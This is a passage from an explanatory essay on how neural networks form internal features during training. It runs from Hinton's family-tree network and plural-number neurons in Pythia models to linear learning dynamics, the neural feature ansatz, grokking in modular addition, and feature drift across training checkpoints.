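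The weight-change rule helps explain how nationality could emerge. The weights from Colin's input neuron change only on facts about Colin, because its x is 0 on all the others. But every question about an English person has an English answer. If a hidden neuron raises the outputs for Italians, it gets positive blame on these questions, and its weights from the English inputs fall. Its weights from the Italian inputs rise on questions about Italians. The 24 people end up in two groups because facts about people of the same nationality produce similar blame.

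None of the six person neurons encoded sex. Hinton attributes this to the choice of relations. "Aunt" already determines that the answer is a woman, whoever the question is about, and one of the relation neurons predicted only the sex of the answer. He suggests that including a relation such as "spouse" would have created more pressure to encode the person's sex. The person neurons therefore left out a property that most people would list first, because it wasn't needed to predict the answer.

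The letter reports correct answers to all four held-out facts. Hinton describes two training runs from different random weights, in which the network answered four and three correctly. Memorised associations between people and answers could not explain this success. During training, the person in each test question had never occurred with the correct answer but had occurred with others, so such associations would have counted against the correct answer.

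Four facts are a very small test, however. In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding*, Paccanaro and Hinton (2000) later acknowledged that the network had trouble generalising when more than four were missing. The experimenters had also shrunk each weight by 0.2% after every update to make the weights easier to read. This technique, called weight decay, left large weights only where they helped reduce the error. Without it, the network learned the training facts in just 573 passes.

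### From family trees to predicting words

Language models learn by the same method, with the next token of real text as the target. The usual loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Suppose a model reads "The secretaries near the cars" and gives "has" a probability of 0.6 and "have" 0.3. If the text continues with "have", the loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. The error on each token's score is the token's probability, minus 1 if it is the correct token, so it is 0.6 for "has" and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for "have".

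These errors determine the error at a neuron in the last block, with the neuron's output vector taking the place of the single outgoing weight. If we ignore the final normalisation, and each unit of activation raises the score of "have" by 1 and lowers that of "has" by 1, the error at the activation is −0.7 · 1 + 0.6 · (−1) = −1.3. The training step therefore pushes the activation up on inputs like this one. In a gated neuron, the error is −1.3 · SiLU(g) at the up value u and −1.3 · u · SiLU′(g) at the gate g, where SiLU′ is the slope of SiLU. If the gate is almost closed, SiLU(g) is close to zero, so the weights of the up value hardly change.

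An attention head that brings information from "secretaries" to "cars" also passes the error back along the same route, in proportion to the attention weight. Neurons at the position of "secretaries" therefore receive part of the error from a verb several words later. Across many sentences, the subject may be secretaries, keys or dogs, and the noun next to the verb may be singular or plural. The subject's number consistently predicts the verb's form, so errors on verbs train earlier layers to encode it.

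*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) separates this influence from two others. First, the activations at "secretaries" also help predict the very next token, "near", so some of the error comes directly from that prediction. Second, a transformer uses the same weights at every position. If training builds a plural detector because of sentences like "The secretaries have", where the verb follows immediately, that detector will also operate in sentences where the verb comes later.

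To measure the role of later tokens, Rofin and colleagues trained models in which errors could not flow back from later positions to earlier ones. In one artificial task, the model had to identify which token most often followed "A" in a random sequence. This requires detecting at each position whether the previous token was "A", which doesn't help predict the next random token. Models trained this way never learned the task.

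Small models trained on children's stories gave a different result. Blocking the error raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29, but probes could still read parts of speech and grammatical relations from the activations about as well as they could without the block. Learning simple syntax, at least in such models, does not depend on error from distant tokens. The study did not separately test whether the activations encoded if the subject was singular or plural, so a distant verb may be only one of several reasons a model learns to encode this, and perhaps not the main one.

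Trained models contain plural detectors. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, examined the open model Pythia-1B on sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet". Early in training, the model preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. In the finished model, they identified ten neurons that activate strongly on plural subjects, one attention head that carries this information to the end of the phrase, and eight neurons at that position that influence the choice of verb. Fixing all these components at their average values removed 78% of the model's preference for the correct verb. Swapping their activations between matching sentences with singular and plural subjects produced 83% of the effect of changing the subject itself.

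The ten subject neurons activate about as much on singular nouns as on words that aren't nouns, so they mark only the plural. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, found a similar asymmetry with a different method. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few learned components. Removing the "plural" components from a plural subject made the small model Pythia-70M produce singular verbs. Removing the corresponding "singular" components had less effect, and two larger models gave similar results. To choose between singular and plural verbs, a model needs to mark only one of the two and can use the other as the default.

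### Why nobody specifies the code

The loss formula contains outputs and targets but no hidden activations, so two networks that produce the same outputs have the same loss, however different their activations are. Backpropagation adjusts hidden neurons based only on their effect on the output. Weight decay adds a preference for small weights, which narrows the choice of internal codes, but it doesn't depend on what a neuron responds to. Training therefore doesn't require the hidden code to be readable by humans.

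In the chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues first drew an exclusive-or network with one hidden neuron that detected when both inputs were on. The inputs also connected directly to the output. When they trained a network of this design, its hidden neuron detected when *neither* input was on after 558 passes. This works equally well because the output has to be 0 in both cases, and the direct connections can handle whichever case the hidden neuron doesn't detect.

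They also trained networks to tell a T from a C, each made of five squares, in any position and at any of four orientations. Every hidden neuron received input from a 3 × 3 patch of the image, and all of them had to use the same weights. Different runs produced different detectors. One responded to the protruding end of the T, another to vertical bars and another to diagonal bars. In the most common solution, the neurons were on by default, and any part of a letter in a neuron's patch turned it off. A C is slightly more compact than a T, so it turned off 20 neurons, while a T turned off 21. Nobody could identify the letter from one of these neurons, because the two letters differed in how many neurons they turned off.

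Some unexpected codes make sense once someone works out the arithmetic. The same researchers trained a network to recognise whether a six-bit string was symmetrical. It needed only two hidden neurons, a more elegant solution than the researchers had thought of. The weights on one half of the string were in the ratio 1:2:4, and mirror-image positions had equal weights with opposite signs. In effect, each neuron treats the two halves as binary numbers and subtracts one from the other. One neuron is on when the difference is positive, the other is on when it is negative, and both are off when the string is symmetrical.

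*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that generate the same picture, some produced by evolutionary search and others by gradient descent. Their internal representations differed greatly, and those from gradient descent were much more disorganised. Kumar and colleagues suspect that similar disorder impairs large models, but their comparison of small networks does not establish that.

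The detectors in language models can also differ from the categories a linguist would use. In Pythia-70M, Solinsky and Pakhomov found a component that seemed to mark plural nouns for people, such as "children", instead of plural nouns in general. Another affected the verb only when other words separated it from the subject. More components marked plural nouns than had any effect on the verb.

Extra hidden neurons make a network's code even harder to read. In the networks that Rumelhart and colleagues described in 1986, neurons often developed a simple interpretation if there were just enough of them for the task. When there were more than necessary, the researchers usually found that the information lay in the pattern across the hidden layer and that individual neurons were difficult to interpret.

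## Which features training finds, and in what order

Training favours some hidden codes over others, even though the loss doesn't specify one. Which features a network finds, and when, depends on the size of its starting weights and on the patterns in its training data. Researchers can calculate this for some simplified networks.

### Lazy and rich training

A network can learn a task while its hidden neurons hardly change. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (Bhandarkar and Hanin, 2026) contrasts neural networks with kernel models, an older method that computes a fixed list of features from the input and learns only how much weight to give each one. A network with many hidden neurons can work in much the same way. Its random starting weights already supply thousands of functions of the input, and training only has to find a combination that produces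 the right outputs.

Researchers call this lazy training. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, describe it as a setting in which training doesn't significantly change the weights. In the simplest theory of lazy training, the hidden representations don't depend on the targets, so a network trained to sort photographs by species would have the same hidden representations as one trained to sort them by colour. In rich training, the hidden neurons change to fit the task, as they did in the family-tree network.

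Small starting weights lead to rich training and large ones to lazy training. To see why, take a linear hidden neuron with one incoming and one outgoing weight, so that its output for an input of 1 is the product of the two weights. Suppose training has to raise this output by 1. If both weights start at 10, the output has to go from 100 to 101, and each weight only grows to about 10.05. If both start at 0.1, the output has to go from 0.01 to 1.01, and each weight grows to about 1.005, ten times its original size.

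Multiplying the network's output by a constant has a similar effect. Simon and colleagues repeated a 2019 experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU neurons learns to imitate a network of three. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the 200 neurons' weights grew and gathered around the directions of the three target neurons. With a multiplier of 30, the loss also fell, but the weights barely moved.

The number of neurons also matters, because many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons, each with an outgoing weight of 1 or −1, and the network divides their total by 100, the square root of their number. To change the output by 1, each incoming weight has to move by only 0.01. If the network divides by 10,000 instead, each has to move by about 1. Theorists who first studied infinitely wide networks divided by the square root and found no feature learning. Others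 later showed that dividing by the number of neurons restores it.

*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) compares the two regimes on a continuous version of exclusive-or. Each of the two inputs is an angle, which counts as "on" between 0 and 180 degrees and "off" otherwise. The network receives the cosine and sine of each angle, four numbers in all. Brandon and colleagues trained networks with 100 hidden neurons, starting some from small random weights and others from large ones, and left one region of angle pairs out of the training data. Only the rich networks gave the right answers in that region.

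The incoming weights help explain the difference. An angle is on exactly when its sine is positive, so the cosines are irrelevant. The rich networks had learned to give the cosines little or no weight, while the lazy networks still mixed all four inputs at random. Angles of 30 and 150 degrees have the same sine, 0.5, but their cosines are 0.87 and −0.87. If a network gives the cosines no weight, both angles produce the same activations, so training on one also trains the network's response to the other. In a lazy network the two angles produce different activations, so what it learns from one may not carry over to the other.

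However, learned features are not always better than fixed ones. Bhandarkar and Hanin calculated the effect of a single step of gradient descent on a deep network without nonlinear functions. In every layer, the step changed the similarities between activation vectors by adding a component aligned with the training targets. This component was stronger in deeper layers, with a ratio of 1 : 5 : 14 across the first three. It could improve predictions on new data when the inputs varied strongly along one direction that was relevant to the target. If the inputs varied equally in all directions, or the dominant direction was irrelevant, no version of the new features could beat the best predictor based on the old ones.

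### Learning one pattern at a time

The order in which features appear is easiest to calculate in a linear network, which can only compute weighted sums of its inputs. Its training is more complicated because the weights of successive layers multiply one another. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the case of two layers of weights.

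They split the training data into independent patterns with a standard technique called singular value decomposition. Each pattern links a combination of inputs to a combination of outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two are correlated. For example, suppose there are two items, each with its own input neuron, and two outputs. The targets are (2.5, 1.5) for the first item and (1.5, 2.5) for the second. We can write them as the sum of two patterns:

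- what the items share, which contributes 2 to both outputs for either item and has a strength of 4;
- what distinguishes them, which adds 0.5 to one output and subtracts 0.5 from the other, and has a strength of 1.

For each pattern, let a be the size of the weights that lead from its inputs to the hidden layer, and b the size of the weights that lead from there to its outputs. The product u = ab is the strength that the network has learned so far, and it should end up equal to s. Gradient descent changes the weights at these rates, with time measured in units of 1 divided by the learning rate:

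rate of change of a = b(s − u)
rate of change of b = a(s − u)

Each weight changes in proportion to the remaining error and to the other weight, as in backpropagation. If a and b start out equal, u changes at the rate 2u(s − u). Growth is slow at first because u is small, fastest when u is half of s, and slow again as the error disappears. The result is an S-shaped curve:

u(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) − 1 + s/u₀)

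Here u₀ is the starting strength. The network has learned half the pattern at time ln(s/u₀ − 1) / (2s). With u₀ = 0.01, this time is ln(399)/8 ≈ 0.75 for the pattern of strength 4 and ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.3 for the pattern of strength 1. The table shows both curves and the network's outputs for the first item.

| Time | Shared pattern (s = 4) | Distinguishing pattern (s = 1) | First output (target 2.5) | Second output (target 1.5) |
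|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.01 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 3.99 | 0.17 | 2.08 | 1.91 |
| 2.3 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 2.25 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.97 | 2.48 | 1.52 |

At time 1.5, the network has learned nearly everything the two items share but only about a sixth of what distinguishes them, so it gives almost the same answer for both. *Neural networks* (2023) describes later work in which linear networks of this kind reproduced several features of how young children learn concepts, including how broad categories gradually divide into finer ones.

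The number of hidden neurons limits how many patterns a network can learn. If there are fewer neurons than patterns, the network learns only the strongest ones. With a single hidden neuron, the network in the example would learn what the items share but never learn to tell them apart.

The order also depends on the starting weights. In this example, the network learns strong patterns first only when the hidden weights have to grow. Reducing u₀ from 0.01 to 0.0001 increases the gap between the two half-learning times from about 1.5 to 3.3. The gap disappears in a lazy version of the example, where a starts at 10 and b at 0 for both patterns. Then a hardly changes, u approaches s at a rate of about 100(s − u), and the network learns half of each pattern by time 0.007, regardless of the pattern's strength.

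The exact formula requires uncorrelated inputs and starting weights arranged so that the patterns don't interfere. Saxe and colleagues also ran simulations from small random weights, using 32 items whose 1,000 properties came from a branching family tree. The linear networks followed the predicted curves fairly closely, with some delay, and so did a nonlinear network on the same task. Saxe and colleagues caution that this agreement probably depends on the task. The agreement can't extend to exclusive-or, which no linear network can compute.

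### The neural feature ansatz

When the linear network has finished learning, a and b are both equal to the square root of s, which is 2 for the shared pattern and 1 for the distinguishing one. The hidden layer therefore has larger incoming weights for the pattern that affects the output more. Radhakrishnan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that a similar relationship holds in neural networks generally. Their neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of a solution) is

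WᵀW ∝ G^α

W is the table of a layer's incoming weights, with one row per neuron. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are the sums of the squared weights on each input, and the other entries measure how much the neurons combine each pair of inputs. G, the average gradient outer product, measures how sensitive the network's output is to the same inputs. Each entry of G is the product of the output's derivatives with respect to a pair of inputs, averaged over the training examples. The exponent α is positive. According to the ansatz, the layer's weights are largest along the input directions to which the output is most sensitive.

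In the example, the output's sensitivities to the two patterns are 4 and 1, so G has the values 16 and 1 along these directions. WᵀW has the values 4 and 1, which are the square roots of G's values, so the ansatz holds with α = ½. If the L layers of a linear network contribute equally to a sensitivity s, each contributes a factor of s^(1/L). WᵀW is then s^(2/L), which is G to the power 1/L. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proved this for linear networks of any depth whose layers start out balanced in this way. Earlier work had shown that weight decay gradually balances layers that start out unbalanced, and Tansley and colleagues used this to prove that the ansatz comes to hold for those networks too as training continues.

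For nonlinear networks, the evidence is mostly experimental. *Average gradient outer product as a mechanism for deep neural collapse* (2024) states the ansatz for every layer, using sensitivities to that layer's inputs, and measures agreement by the cosine similarity between the two sides. Researchers have reported good agreement in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks and in transformers. Simon and colleagues call the ansatz "heuristic and inexact", although it often predicts the most important directions very accurately. Tansley and colleagues trained ReLU networks of two to five layers on a function of 20 inputs that varied along only five directions. The first layer's weights also became concentrated in five directions, more clearly with more data.

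The ansatz can also be used to learn features without a neural network. The recursive feature machine fits a kernel model, computes G, uses G to rescale the inputs, and repeats these steps several times. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy of 85.1% for this method on 120 datasets, compared with 83.7% for the same kind of kernel model with fixed features. The method can also reproduce grokking, in which a network starts to answer new questions correctly long after it has fitted the training data. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) showed this on modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders.

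Tansley and colleagues found a simple network for which the ansatz fails. It has two neurons and perfectly computes its target, ReLU(x1) + ReLU(x2), with inputs that are equally likely to be positive or negative. Each neuron reads only one input, so WᵀW has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. The output is sensitive to each input half the time and to both a quarter of the time, so G has ½ on the diagonal and ¼ elsewhere. G is three times as large along x1 + x2 as along x1 − x2, while WᵀW is the same in every direction, so WᵀW is not proportional to any positive power of G.

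Adding a third neuron with input x1 + x2 and an outgoing weight of 0 makes the ansatz hold exactly, with α = 1, even though the neuron contributes nothing to the output. Agreement with the ansatz therefore doesn't prove that the weights reflect what the network uses, although weight decay would shrink such an idle neuron.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived an alternative that must hold whenever training with weight decay has converged:

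WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ gᵢhᵢᵀ

Here hᵢ is the layer's input for training example i, gᵢ lists the derivatives of the loss with respect to that input, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of weight decay. At convergence, the weight decay term in each weight's gradient exactly cancels the term from the training examples, and multiplying the resulting equation by Wᵀ gives the formula. For a single linear neuron with an input of 1, a target of 4 and λ = 0.1, training ends with a² = b² = 3.9. The output is 0.1 too low, so g is −0.1 × 3.9 = −0.39, and the right-hand side is 0.39/0.1 = 3.9, which matches the squared weight.

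In networks with five hidden layers trained on images, this formula generally matched the weights better than the ansatz did. Boix-Adsera and colleagues also constructed cases in which the ansatz is almost uncorrelated with the weights while their formula still holds. They show that the two relations are often similar, which helps explain why the ansatz usually works. Both describe how a trained network's weights and sensitivities are related. Because they require derivatives from that network, they can't be used to predict from the data alone which features it will find.

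### Deep learning as low-degree filtering

Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering*, propose a theory that does start from the data and also applies to nonlinear tasks. They consider networks with very small starting weights, which are much smaller in later layers than in earlier ones. In this limit, the layers effectively train one after another and the neurons within a layer don't influence each other. Early training then approximates a fixed procedure, which Dandi and colleagues call neural low-degree filtering:

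1. For every pair of the layer's inputs, multiply the two inputs and the target together, and average the result over the training examples.
2. Find the directions along which the resulting table has the largest values, positive or negative. Keep these, along with the direction that is most correlated with the target by itself, and discard the rest.
3. Mix the directions at random, apply a nonlinear function, and use the results as the inputs of the next layer.

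After the last layer, a weighted sum produces the output. The filtering is "low-degree" because it uses only correlations of the target with single inputs or with products of two inputs.

Exclusive-or shows how this works. Let 1 stand for "on" and −1 for "off", and let the target be 1 when exactly one of x1 and x2 is on and −1 otherwise. We can add an irrelevant third input, x3, that is on half the time at random. No single input is correlated with the target, but the product x1·x2 is always its exact opposite. The table from the first step is therefore:

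| | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| x2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The table has the value −1 along x1 + x2, 1 along x1 − x2 and 0 along x3. The filter keeps the two combinations and discards x3. A nonlinear function can then finish the task. For example, the square of x1 + x2 is 4 when x1 and x2 agree and 0 when they differ. The hand-built exclusive-or network also used the sum x1 + x2.

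The theory predicts that, within a layer, directions with larger values in the table grow faster, much as strong patterns do in a linear network. It also predicts that the amount of data matters, because a finite sample contains chance correlations, and a feature becomes learnable only when its real correlation with the target exceeds them. Chance correlations shrink in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, so a feature with half the correlation needs about four times as many examples, other things being equal.

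A later layer can learn a complex feature only after earlier layers have learned the simpler features that make it up, and those must themselves be correlated with the target. Suppose the target is the product x1·x2·x3·x4 of four random inputs, each 1 or −1. A deep network could compute x1·x2 and x3·x4 first and then multiply them, but neither product is correlated with the target, so training doesn't pick them out. If the target is instead x1·x2 + x3·x4 + x1·x2·x3·x4, both pairs are correlated with it. The first layer can then detect them, and a later layer can multiply them to get the fourfold product. Dandi and colleagues call this property of a task low-degree compositionality, and argue that depth makes learning efficient only for tasks that have it.

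Filtering can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. For one artificial task of this type with d inputs, a method with fixed features needs on the order of d⁴ examples to do better than guessing, while filtering needs on the order of d^2.5. With 100 inputs, d⁴ is 100 million and d^2.5 is 100,000. In experiments with 80 to 140 inputs, the error dropped at about the predicted number of examples.

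Dandi and colleagues also tested the theory on small photographs of animals and vehicles. The features appeared in different layers at close to the numbers of examples the theory predicted. Filtering roughly matched the early stages of layer-by-layer gradient descent, and did better when data were scarce. However, ordinary training updates all layers together and usually continues far beyond this early stage. Repeated passes over the data can also uncover features that at first have no low-degree correlation with the target.

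The theory predicts which directions a layer keeps, but the third step mixes them randomly, so each neuron responds to a mixture that comes from its starting weights. If training did nothing else, single neurons would rarely have a clear meaning. The plural neurons of Pythia-1B suggest that something else in training, which the approximation leaves out, can align features with neurons.

### How far a theory of training reaches

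In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that results like these are the beginnings of a scientific theory of training, which they call learning mechanics. Some of their best evidence comes from large models. A language model's loss falls predictably, following a power law, as developers increase computing power, data and the number of weights. The analysis of width that separates lazy from rich training also lets engineers work out how to adjust the learning rate as a network gets wider, so they can tune it on a small model and reuse it for a large one.

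These predictions are about systems that people use, and they lend plausibility to the claim that a theory is emerging. But they concern totals and averages, such as the loss over a whole dataset, and two models with the same loss may have learned different features. Even for the loss, nobody can reliably calculate the power law's exponent in advance from the data and the architecture.

Predicting a particular feature is much harder. To calculate when Pythia-1B would develop its plural neurons using the formula for linear networks, we would need the strength of the pattern that links plural subjects to verb forms. This strength comes directly from the inputs and targets in a linear network, but in a language model it depends on what the earlier layers already compute and on whether attention carries the information to the right position, both of which change during training. Low-degree filtering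 allows for changing representations, but only by treating the layers as if they trained in sequence, and its tests used fully connected and convolutional networks.

Simon and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that a theory of large language models will take considerable time, and list several missing pieces. No general solvable model combines nonlinear functions of the input with the training dynamics of a deep network. There is also no theory of natural data that would identify the patterns in text that a model learns from. Researchers haven't agreed on a mathematical definition of a feature, which makes it hard to test a prediction that a model will learn a particular one.

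They answer sceptics by pointing out that other sciences took decades to mature and that partial theories are already useful. They expect progress on these open problems within the next decade, but they don't expect learning mechanics to explain on its own what features mean. They compare learning mechanics to physics and interpretability to biology.

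## What is seen when representations are followed through training

Theory can't yet predict when a language model will develop its plural neurons, but researchers can observe when they appear. Developers often save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Researchers can run the same inputs through each checkpoint and see how the activations change.

### A circular code for addition

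The most complete study of this kind, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023), examined a very small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The network had a single block with 512 ReLU neurons and was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the others, where its accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. This delay is an example of grokking.

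The finished network treats each number as a position on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. Adding 1 turns the hand by k/113 of a full circle, where k is a whole number called the frequency. The embedding of each input contains the cosine and sine of its angle, and the attention and MLP layers combine these using a standard identity, with w = 2πk/113:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

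A similar identity gives the sine. The sine and cosine together give the sum's position on the circle, and sums past 113 wrap around. For every possible answer c, the network then computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

With only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the correct one, which scores 1. With k = 14, an answer that is 8 too high moves the hand by 8 × 14 = 112 steps of 1/113, almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up their scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the answer that is 8 too high scores about 1.4.

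For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activation. When Nanda and colleagues replaced these activations with the formula's values, the loss rose by only 3%. So single neurons had a clear role, but none of them represented a number such as 7. Each was strongly active at regular intervals around the circle, so the pairs that activated it most would look random to anyone who didn't know about the circle.

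To find out when this code formed, Nanda and colleagues computed two kinds of loss at earlier checkpoints. For one, they kept only the five frequencies in the network's output scores. For the other, they removed those frequencies and measured the loss on the training pairs.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
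| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The circular code grew for about 8,000 epochs while test performance hardly changed. Meanwhile, the network came to depend on the code even for pairs it had already memorised. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay removed the memorised solution, which needed larger weights to perform the same task. Without weight decay or a similar penalty, the networks never grokked.

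Later work supports this explanation. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Varma and colleagues described grokking in 2023 as a competition between a memorising circuit and a more efficient general one. They used this account to predict "ungrokking", in which a network that generalises goes back to memorising, and confirmed it by experiment. But the measures in the table depend on knowing the final mechanism, so researchers can use them only in retrospect to tell when the code grew. Nanda and colleagues had no way to predict when the jump would come.

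### Early and late features in language models

Nobody knows the complete algorithm of a large language model, so researchers have to search its checkpoints for features without knowing what they will find. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on several checkpoints at once. It gives each feature one activation per token but a separate direction vector at each checkpoint, and the vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present there.

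Ge and colleagues applied this method to a middle layer of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B at 32 points in training. Some features already existed in the random starting network and gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Before then, the models had mainly learned how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. Around the same step, the directions of most features became nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones.

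Features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between training steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which detect that a sequence is repeating and help predict its next token, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In sentences like "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before those that mark the end of the phrase between subject and verb. Among 100 features that another language model rated for complexity, the more complex ones tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31.

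Some features emerged abruptly and others gradually. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report that features representing categories of meaning emerged at clear thresholds in training time and model size. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes an ability that depended on both. The OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion weights could both copy a repeated label from a prompt at the earliest checkpoint tested. By 630 billion tokens, the larger model could also choose a label that occurred only once by matching its class. The smaller model had not learned to do this even after 4 trillion tokens.

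Features also keep changing after performance has levelled off. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) looked for the features with the most effect on subject-verb agreement. Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from near chance to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training. At 1 billion tokens, its important features included detectors for the word piece "-ans" and the noun "woman". By 4 billion, they included a detector for plural nouns that refer to people, much like the component that Solinsky and Pakhomov found in Pythia-70M. By 286 billion, the model had features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions", although its accuracy had barely changed.

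Bayazit and colleagues saw a similar shift in the multilingual model BLOOM-1B, where shared detectors replaced separate ones for different languages. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and much of Hindi's overlap came from punctuation.

A rise in accuracy can also come later than the representation behind it. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines the readout, the final weights that turn the residual stream into token scores. At training step 512, a probe could tell almost perfectly from Pythia-6.9B's last layer whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural, while the model's choice of verb was still at chance. He, Shen and colleagues then trained small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. When the readout learned faster, the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's closed sooner, and the final loss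 hardly changed. The point in training when a model starts to answer correctly may therefore reflect how its readout has developed.

The same study shows how much these histories depend on which checkpoints are used. When He and colleagues fitted a dictionary to the readout weights of Pythia-1B, 24% of the dictionary's features peaked early and then faded. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, only 0.02% did. The fading features that Ge and colleagues found in activations may also depend on the earliest checkpoints.

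### Lasting features, changing neurons

In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained separate sparse autoencoders at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models and matched features that were active on the same tokens. Features appeared and disappeared about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than later. About 50 features in each model lasted through most of training. In Pythia-160M, 73% of these existed by step 1,000, when the model still predicted text very poorly.

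The lasting features also seemed to matter more. Removing them from Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.90, compared with 0.57 for a similar group of less persistent features, although the margins of error overlap. The difference was clearer in Pythia-410M, where the increases were 0.52 and 0.14. The tokens that activated a lasting feature were largely settled by step 1,000, but the feature's direction kept changing for most of training. When Stecher and colleagues put the directions from step 1,000 back into the final dictionary, this harmed the model about as much as removing the features.

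Neurons can be much less stable than this. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, followed 169 elements of Python, such as the keyword "for", through the training of OpenCoder-1.5B. At each checkpoint, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons (7,373 of 147,456) that responded most to each element. For 16 elements, the grammar determines what must come next at certain points, so Wilam could also measure how well the model predicted it.

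These predictions stopped improving within the first 4% of training, but the set of neurons kept changing for all 169 elements. Of the neurons selected at 84 billion tokens, only 14% were still in the set at 2 trillion. Removing the old set at that point did not clearly do more harm than removing random neurons, while removing the current set did. However, 57% of the neurons that left a set were back in it at a later checkpoint, compared with 17% of similar neurons outside it. Wilam concludes that a lasting pool of neurons can perform the task, and that which of them are active keeps changing.

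A probe could still identify the Python elements with more than 99% accuracy, so the activation vector as a whole still carried the information. This may be why Stecher and colleagues found such stable firing patterns, since they tracked features of the whole vector rather than individual neurons. But the two studies used different models, and Wilam followed only one training run. The learning rate was also constant for most of that run. The neurons changed more slowly in a branch where the learning rate fell, but the training data changed at the same time, so the cause is unclear.

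### Recursive generalization

A neuron can also keep its old role and add new ones. Cammarata describes a neuron in a language model that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", a phrase that doesn't contain "iy". He calls this recursive generalization and compares it to a branch that sprouts smaller branches. In the finished model, "iy" and "do it yourself" look like unrelated triggers, but they are connected through the intermediate step, "diy".

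Cammarata first described the idea in a 2021 paper he co-wrote, before he had followed neurons through training. He has since watched them grow and writes that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked. He also retrained InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, and chose to follow the neurons that were hardest to interpret. They, too, expanded to neighbouring triggers. This choice makes it less likely that he picked only convenient examples, but judging whether two triggers are neighbours requires interpretation, and a connection is easier to see when one is looking for it. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and uses it to argue against superposition.

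Backpropagation may explain why neurons grow in this way. Suppose a neuron that detects "diy" raises the scores of words about home repairs. These words are also likely after "do it yourself", so a higher activation on that phrase would lower the loss, and training strengthens the neuron's response to it. Because a neuron usually learns little or nothing from inputs that don't activate it, new triggers should tend to be inputs that already activate it a little.

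Wilam's results suggest that this explanation is incomplete, because neurons lose roles as well as gain them. The two observations may still be compatible, because Wilam's sets contain thousands of neurons per Python element and many of these neurons may respond only weakly, while Cammarata focuses on what activates a neuron strongly.

### Do separately trained networks agree?

If training data completely determined a network's representations, two networks trained from different random weights would have the same ones. Wilam cites work from 2024 and 2025 by Gurnee, Nandan and their colleagues, who identified "universal" neurons that recur across such networks, and considers it compatible with the drift in OpenCoder. Comparing learned features is harder because, as He and colleagues point out, dictionaries trained from different random weights find partly different features. A mismatch between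 two networks could therefore come from the dictionaries rather than the networks themselves.

Huh and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2024. According to their Platonic representation hypothesis, networks with different training data, tasks and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) explains that in this shared model, multiplying the vectors of two events together, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the results gives their pointwise mutual information:

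PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)·P(b))]

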